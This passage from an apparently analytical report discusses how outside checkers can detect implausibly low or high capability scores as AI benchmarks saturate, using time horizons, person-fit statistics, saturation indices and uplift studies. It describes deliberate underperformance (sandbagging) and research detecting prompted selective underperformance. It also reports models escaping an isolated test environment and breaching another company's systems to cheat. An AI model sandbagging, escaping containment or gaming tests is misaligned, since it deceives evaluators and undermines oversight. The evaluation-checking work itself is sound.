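Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty most for the models with the longest time horizons. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. A checker who compared a time horizon from the new task set with a prediction fitted to the old one could therefore flag a difference that came from the choice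 of tasks and not from the model.

The larger set soon had too few tasks as well. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly influence the estimates, which are therefore often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

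To see why the longest tasks matter so much, suppose the slope is 1 and the set has ten 30-hour tasks. A model with a time horizon of 100 hours would pass 7.7 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 200 hours would pass 8.7. Doubling the time horizon would therefore add only one success on average, and chance alone moves the count by more than that.

METR responded with harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but a program cannot grade them against a fixed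 answer. This is one reason to take seriously the claim in the title of Kinniment and colleagues' report that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

AISI met the same problem in hacking. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, so even this hardest level was too easy on average to locate the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. AISI also built longer tasks that involve attacking whole networks, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved even the hardest, Zero Energy, in all 12 completed runs.

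A perfect record sets a lower limit on a model's time horizon but no upper limit. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is probably above 78%. On a curve with a slope of 1, that means the time horizon is probably at least 3.5 times as long as a human needs to complete the range. It could be 10 or 100 times as long, and telling these apart would require a longer task.

### Which questions a model fails

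Question-level results can be useful even without harder questions. In educational testing, testers use them in person-fit checks to find test-takers whose right and wrong answers form an unlikely pattern. Someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or answered carelessly, even if their total score looks normal.

Suppose a model takes ten questions, and its estimated ability gives it a 90% chance on five of them and 10% on the other five. The chance that it passes only the five easy questions is 35%, and the chance that it passes only the five hard ones is one in ten billion, but both patterns give a score of 5 out of 10. The usual statistic for how unusual a pattern is takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the average for a test-taker of that ability, and divides by the standard deviation.

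Fonseca Rivera and colleagues modelled each question separately on 196 of HarmBench's requests. They used the same kind of instruction to be cautious as in their ability check, but limited it to one category of request or to requests with a trigger phrase. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It worked much worse when the instruction applied to every question, because the model then looked like an ordinary one of a different ability. The models were only prompted to behave this way, and the researchers expect models trained to hide it to be harder to catch.

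In biology or cyber tests, person-fit statistics can reveal uneven underperformance, such as refusals on one topic or a broken tool on some tasks. They would usually miss poor elicitation by the developer that affected every task equally. Detecting that requires comparing the model's scores with its predicted ability.

Near the ceiling, which questions a model misses can be more informative than how many it misses. On the 40-question test with an expected score of 98%, suppose 25 questions are so easy that a properly tested model has a 99% chance of answering each correctly. It would miss two or more of those 25 only 2.6% of the time, but would miss two or more on the whole test 19% of the time. Questions too easy to help rank models can therefore still help to detect a strong model that fails them. Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain such failures, since weaker models passed the same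 questions.

If an analyst picks the questions that every earlier model passed, the models will have passed some of them by luck, so a new model will fail the selected questions more often than expected. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the questions with half of the earlier models and measuring the failure rate with the other half.

Honest models also produce unusual answer patterns. A one-ability formula implies that a stronger model has a better chance on every question, which is often false. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two models whose totals differed by 7 right answers out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Two other models had nearly equal totals on questions about humorous names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option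 was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Specialisation and answer format can both cause a person-fit flag, so it would need the same follow-up as a flag on the total.

### What transcripts add

The transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, could show differences between two models that both pass a question. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether it does. For each half-year period, the researchers called a question saturated if the three strongest models from the previous period had all passed it. They then predicted the new models' ability on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated ones.

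The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. On two sets of hacking tasks, one of them Cybench, the method's error was 0.26 and the baseline's was 1.39. Removing the record of tool use from the hacking transcripts raised the method's error to 0.79, so on those tasks much of the signal came from how the tested models used their tools.

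This adds new information, which reweighting the same passes and fails does not. But the method failed badly once, on maths in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared. It underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability, with a mean squared error of 6.20. An auditor who relied on it then would have expected too little of the new models, so a low reported score would have looked reasonable.

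### Question-level results are rarely public

Fithian and ErnestScribbler could each analyse METR's time horizons because METR publishes its raw data. Developers rarely publish theirs for dangerous-capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports against a list of what they should disclose about chemical and biological tests, and found that they often leave out even the basics. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its laboratory-protocol questions and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

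There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since their text could help an attacker and published questions can end up in training data. But IRT and person-fit checks need only a grid showing which model passed which question, with a code in place of each question's text. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for requiring question-level data releases. If a developer included its older models in the grid, along with difficulty ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues, outsiders could see whether a new model had failed questions that its predecessors passed. The grid would still give no information about a task so long that no model had finished it.

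## When does a test stop being usable for flagging anomalies?

A test stops being usable for flagging anomalies once it can't detect the smallest shortfall a checker cares about. Near the ceiling, this usually happens some time after the test has stopped ranking the best models. Near the floor, a new test may be unusable from release. Most published criteria for retiring tests concern ranking, so following them can mean retiring a test that could still flag anomalies or keeping one that never could.

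### Five models that score alike

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models' scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the test is stagnant. Models have bunched together at some lower level, and scores may spread out again when a new kind of model appears.

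Their saturation index measures the bunching:

spread = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−spread²)

The standard error is √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*), where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and *m* is the square root of the number of questions. The index is 1 when all five models score the same and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

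Suppose the top five models score 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% on a test of 400 questions. Then *m* is 20, and the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth scores is 7.5 percentage points. The 4-point gap is 0.53 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.29), or 0.75.

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because the tests in their study ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors. For a single test, though, the choice matters a great deal. With *m* set to the full 400, the standard error in the example falls to 1.7 points and the index to 0.003, which counts as very low. When they varied this setting, the order of the tests changed little (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92), but only about a fifth of the tests stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking tests than for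 deciding whether to retire one.

With the standard setting, 29 of the 60 language-model tests the researchers studied had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. The share with a high or very high index was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the factors together. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the tests were private. None of the 60 tested dangerous biology or hacking skills.

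The index cannot separate saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Scores of 8%, 7%, 6%, 5% and 4% on the same 400 questions also give 0.75. Scores of 60%, 58%, 56%, 54% and 52% give nearly the same value (0.77), although a test is best at detecting small shortfalls when models score around 50%. In that case, the index reflects only that the five models are about equally able.

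SecureBio's virology test is a borderline case. The five highest Claude scores on Anthropic's original version ranged from 48.3% to 59%, which gives an index of 0.66, just below the high range. The index does not show whether the test is saturated or stagnant.

### Rules based on the range of scores

Epoch AI uses a simpler rule for the ECI. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling, lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with nothing but scores near 100% could have almost any ability above a certain level, so its index would depend mostly on the assumptions of the fit. Once a model qualifies, it keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones, which still carry a little information. (Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions only a minimum of four test results, without the range.)

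The rule is about models, but it also suggests a working range for tests. On a logistic curve, scores go from 10% to 90% over 4.4 / slope points of ability. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that is 21 points, or about 18 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it is 55 points, or almost four years. These estimates roughly match Epoch AI's observation that tests tend to saturate within one to three years. For checking reports, though, the range should not be symmetric, because a shortfall is much easier to see near the top than near the bottom.

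*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) ranks 158 tests by combining three measures with nearly equal weights: how well a test separates models, how much room is left for scores to rise, and how many capable models report it. The number of models reporting a test is useful to an outside checker, who needs many earlier scores to fit a curve. Room to rise is a poor guide for this purpose because it is greatest for tests at the floor. ZeroBench ranks 7th with results from only six models, whose weighted average score is about 14%. AIME 2025, a maths test with results from 61 models and an average near 89%, ranks 16th. A checker would find it easier to catch a reported score that is far too low on the maths test.

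*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists seven grounds for withdrawing a test, including saturation, leaked questions and wrong answer keys. The list has no numerical thresholds and is meant to work more like case law. The paper also allows for partial withdrawal, in which the maintainers drop or repair the bad questions and keep the rest. This would often be enough near a ceiling, where two or three faulty questions can set off a false alarm. It would not have been enough for the virology questions in MMLU, where an earlier review found errors in 57% of those it examined.

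### The shortfall that matters

For an outside check, the natural criterion is to stop using a test to flag anomalies when the smallest shortfall it can show is larger than the smallest one worth knowing about.

A year of frontier progress is one reasonable choice for the second. That is about 14 ECI points, the gap between OpenAI's o3 (147) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161) in Epoch AI's data. A report that far below a model's real level would make the model look like one from the previous generation or earlier.

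On the test of 40 equally hard questions with a slope of 0.21, a checker can detect a 14-point shortfall four times in five when the expected score is between about 10% and 99.6%. If the checker needed to detect a shortfall of half a year of progress, the range would shrink to roughly 20% to 95%. Both ranges are best cases, and faulty questions narrow them. A checker who allows for two wrong answer keys can't raise a flag near the ceiling until a model misses five questions, which lowers the upper limit for a 14-point shortfall to about 99%.

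A model's expected score on this test rises from 95% to 99.6% as its ability increases by 12 points. The test would therefore stay useful for catching shortfalls equal to a year of progress for about ten months after the leading scores reached 95%.

The 14 points are a matter of judgement, and a developer's own threshold may be a better guide. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores 80% or more, and the expected score is 98%. A reported score would have to be more than 18 points too low to fall below the threshold, and this test can detect a shortfall of 8, so it would probably flag any report low enough to change the developer's decision. If the threshold were 95%, a shortfall of 4 points would be enough to change the decision, and the test would probably miss it.

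### Where the criteria disagree

A test that fails both rules can still reveal a score that is far too low. Suppose the five best models score 100%, 100%, 97.5%, 97.5% and 95% on the 40 questions. The test fails both rules because the saturation index is 0.72 and no score lies between 10% and 90%. But if the next model should score 98% and its reported score is too low by a year of progress, that score will be about 72%, with 11 questions missed. A properly tested model would miss that many less than once in a billion attempts.

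If the scores are flipped so that the five models get 5%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 0% and 0%, the index is still 0.72, but no reported score could be low enough to raise a flag.

A test that no longer ranks the leading models because they have reached its ceiling can still expose a reported score that is far too low, as long as developers keep running it. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest demoting saturated tests to basic "sanity checks". Developers tend to drop them instead, as Anthropic did with Cybench and CyberGym. This is understandable, since long cyber tests cost money and no longer measure progress once saturated. But outsiders then lose an easy way to check whether the model was set up properly.

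When developers stop reporting a test, the missing scores are also hard to interpret because they don't show why the test was left out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two general tests on which the strongest models score near the maximum. The paper interprets many such gaps as a response to saturation but notes that a developer may also leave out a test for strategic reasons or to save money.

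### What a reported score allows an outsider to infer

The conclusions a checker can draw depend on whether the report matches the prediction and on where the prediction lies on the curve. The table's numbers are for the 40-question test.

| Predicted score | Report matches prediction | Report is below prediction | Report is above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the floor (2%) | Almost nothing. The model may lack the skill, or the developer may have failed to draw it out. | Nothing. Even a score of zero is ordinary. | The model has more of the skill than predicted, the curve was wrong about the test, or the score is inflated. |
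| Middle (50%) | A shortfall of more than about 4 index points is unlikely, if the prediction is sound. | A gap of 15 percentage points or more deserves a flag. Possible causes include weak elicitation, refusals, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and a model that is weak in this field. | The model may be specialised in this field, or the tester may have used better tools, more attempts or leaked questions. |
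| Near the ceiling (98%) | A shortfall of more than about 8 points is unlikely. A smaller one could go unseen. | One or two extra misses could be chance or faulty questions. Ten extra misses point to a real problem. | Nothing. The model could be slightly or vastly stronger than predicted. |

The column for matching reports is the easiest to misuse. A matching report is reassuring only if the earlier scores were sound. If every developer had elicited its models equally badly, the curve would reflect the poor elicitation, and each new report would fit it.

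Scores above the prediction deserve some suspicion too. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber test had broken out of their isolated environment. They got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score from such a run would overstate the models' ability at the tested task, although the break-in itself was evidence of considerable hacking skill.

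### A replacement starts at the floor

Test designers now aim for low starting scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, so that it lasts. It also relays advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement. This makes sense for tracking progress, but it means that every new test starts with scores too low for a checker to detect a shortfall.

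The length of the wait depends on the slope. If the leading model scores 1% at launch and the slope is 0.21, the frontier must rise another 11 points for the top score to reach 10%, which takes about ten months at the recent pace. With a slope of 0.08, it must rise 30 points, which takes just over two years.

One model in the middle range isn't enough to fit a curve, and the first few may all come from the same developer. Suppose the expected score on a test reaches 10% at an ability of 156. On Epoch AI's list of general indexes, the first five models above 156 were all from OpenAI, released between February and April 2026. The first from another developer was Claude Opus 4.8, at the end of May. A curve fitted in April would have described how OpenAI's models do on the test, including any strengths specific to them and any habits in how OpenAI tests them.

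Some replacements have no top score. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has models attack real systems because models were solving a growing share of the established tests. In one challenge, a model chained several flaws together in a new way to reach private information on a mobile device. Such attacks are more realistic than staged puzzles, but nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so a result is hard to express as a share of what is possible. Epoch AI left one set of Anthropic's exploit results out of its cyber index partly because the maximum achievable score was unclear.

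### Spreading out the difficulty

A test whose questions vary widely in difficulty stays usable for longer. However, Ihle and Bynke point out that it has few questions at each difficulty level, so its results are noisier.

The next table gives the standard error of the estimated ability, in index points, for two versions of a 1,000-question test in which each question has a slope of 0.2. In one version, all the questions have the same difficulty. In the other, their difficulties are spread evenly over 100 index points around that value. The standard errors include only the effect of chance in the answers.

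| Model's distance from the average difficulty | All questions equally hard | Difficulty spread over 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 0.8 |

A test with questions spread from easy to hard is less precise in the middle of its range, but its precision is nearly the same throughout. That tradeoff suits a checker looking for shortfalls of several points. Weaker models can also pass some of the easy questions, so the test gives usable scores from the start.

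The obstacle to keeping a test usable is writing hard questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, only a small set of very hard questions remains informative, and only elite experts can write them. In their economic model, the cost of replacing those questions rises faster and faster with model ability. That conclusion follows from an assumption about costs, though they also present hiring data on more than a thousand professionals that show a pay premium for this expertise. The problem is probably worse in virology than in general knowledge, because fewer people can write the questions and some of what they know is too dangerous to put in a test. A test of 40 long hacking tasks also has too few tasks to cover many difficulty levels well.

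### Linking the old test to the new one

If models take both tests for a while, a tester can combine their results, as Epoch AI does in the ECI. Epoch AI also keeps older tests in the index because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise.

Models need to start taking both tests before scores on the old one approach its ceiling. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, and one model scores 95% on the old test and 5% on the new one. Each score locates the model to within about 4.4 index points, so the estimated difference in difficulty between the tests is uncertain by about 6 points. If the model instead scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, that uncertainty is 3.4 points. Using four such models would halve it, if their errors are independent. A developer that waits until the old test is exhausted before starting the new one gets the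 least precise link between them. If it also drops the old test the same day, it gets no link. The general index can stand in for the old test, but this doesn't show whether the two tests measure the same skill.

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that testers can also run a replacement test on the models that took the old one, without retraining them. This gives a curve right away and lets one tester use the same tools and number of attempts for every model. But it helps little with a hard, steep test, as the next table shows. The table uses Epoch AI's ability values and two imaginary tests, both with a difficulty of 165.

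| Model | Released | ECI | Expected score, slope 0.21 | Expected score, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0.05% | 5% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 37% | 45% |

Only the two newest models score above 10% on the steep test, while four of the five do on the gentle one, so rerunning older models works best when the questions vary widely in difficulty. Whoever reruns them needs access to both the questions and the old models, which for a private test means the developer.

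Publishing results question by question would help with both kinds of link, since a few shared questions could connect two tests even if no model had taken both in full. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing the questions makes a test less useful, because models learn them, while publishing how the test was built, scored and maintained makes it more trustworthy. They favour protected, regularly refreshed pools of questions under independent oversight. A table showing which questions each model passed or failed, without the question texts, would fit that arrangement.

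Every score also has to be reported with the version of the test that produced it, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. They suggest that the EU's AI Office publish lists of withdrawn tests for dangerous capabilities, with instructions for interpreting the old scores. Developers selling in the EU would then have to update their reports. The instructions might be more useful than the list to someone checking for anomalies, because an old score near a ceiling still sets a lower limit on ability.

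### When no test has range left

When question sets and staged tasks are no longer usable, developers turn to studies with people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on a model before release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans for imaginary scenarios. One group used ordinary internet search, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan graded the plans against criteria the researchers had set in advance.

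In all four fields, the model sometimes gave instructions that the experts rated as good as an expert teacher's. But it improved people's plans enough to meet the criteria only in the radiological field. A question set would have shown that the instructions were good, but not this difference between fields.

Studies with people can also have floor effects. CSIS describes one in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps. The two results are compatible because the same odds ratio means a smaller difference in success rates when success is rare. If half of the internet group succeeds at a task, 4.7 times the odds means a success rate of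 82% with the model. If only 1% succeed, it means 4.5%. In two groups of about 76 people, that is one success versus three or four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

These studies are better evidence about harm than any question set, but they can hardly be used to flag anomalies. Each one covers a model or two, with its own participants, tasks and grading, so there is no series of comparable earlier scores for predicting the next one. An outsider can check whether the developer set its criteria in advance, included a comparison group and kept graders from knowing which group each participant was in. But someone would have to watch the study or repeat it to find out whether the participants used the model as effectively as possible.
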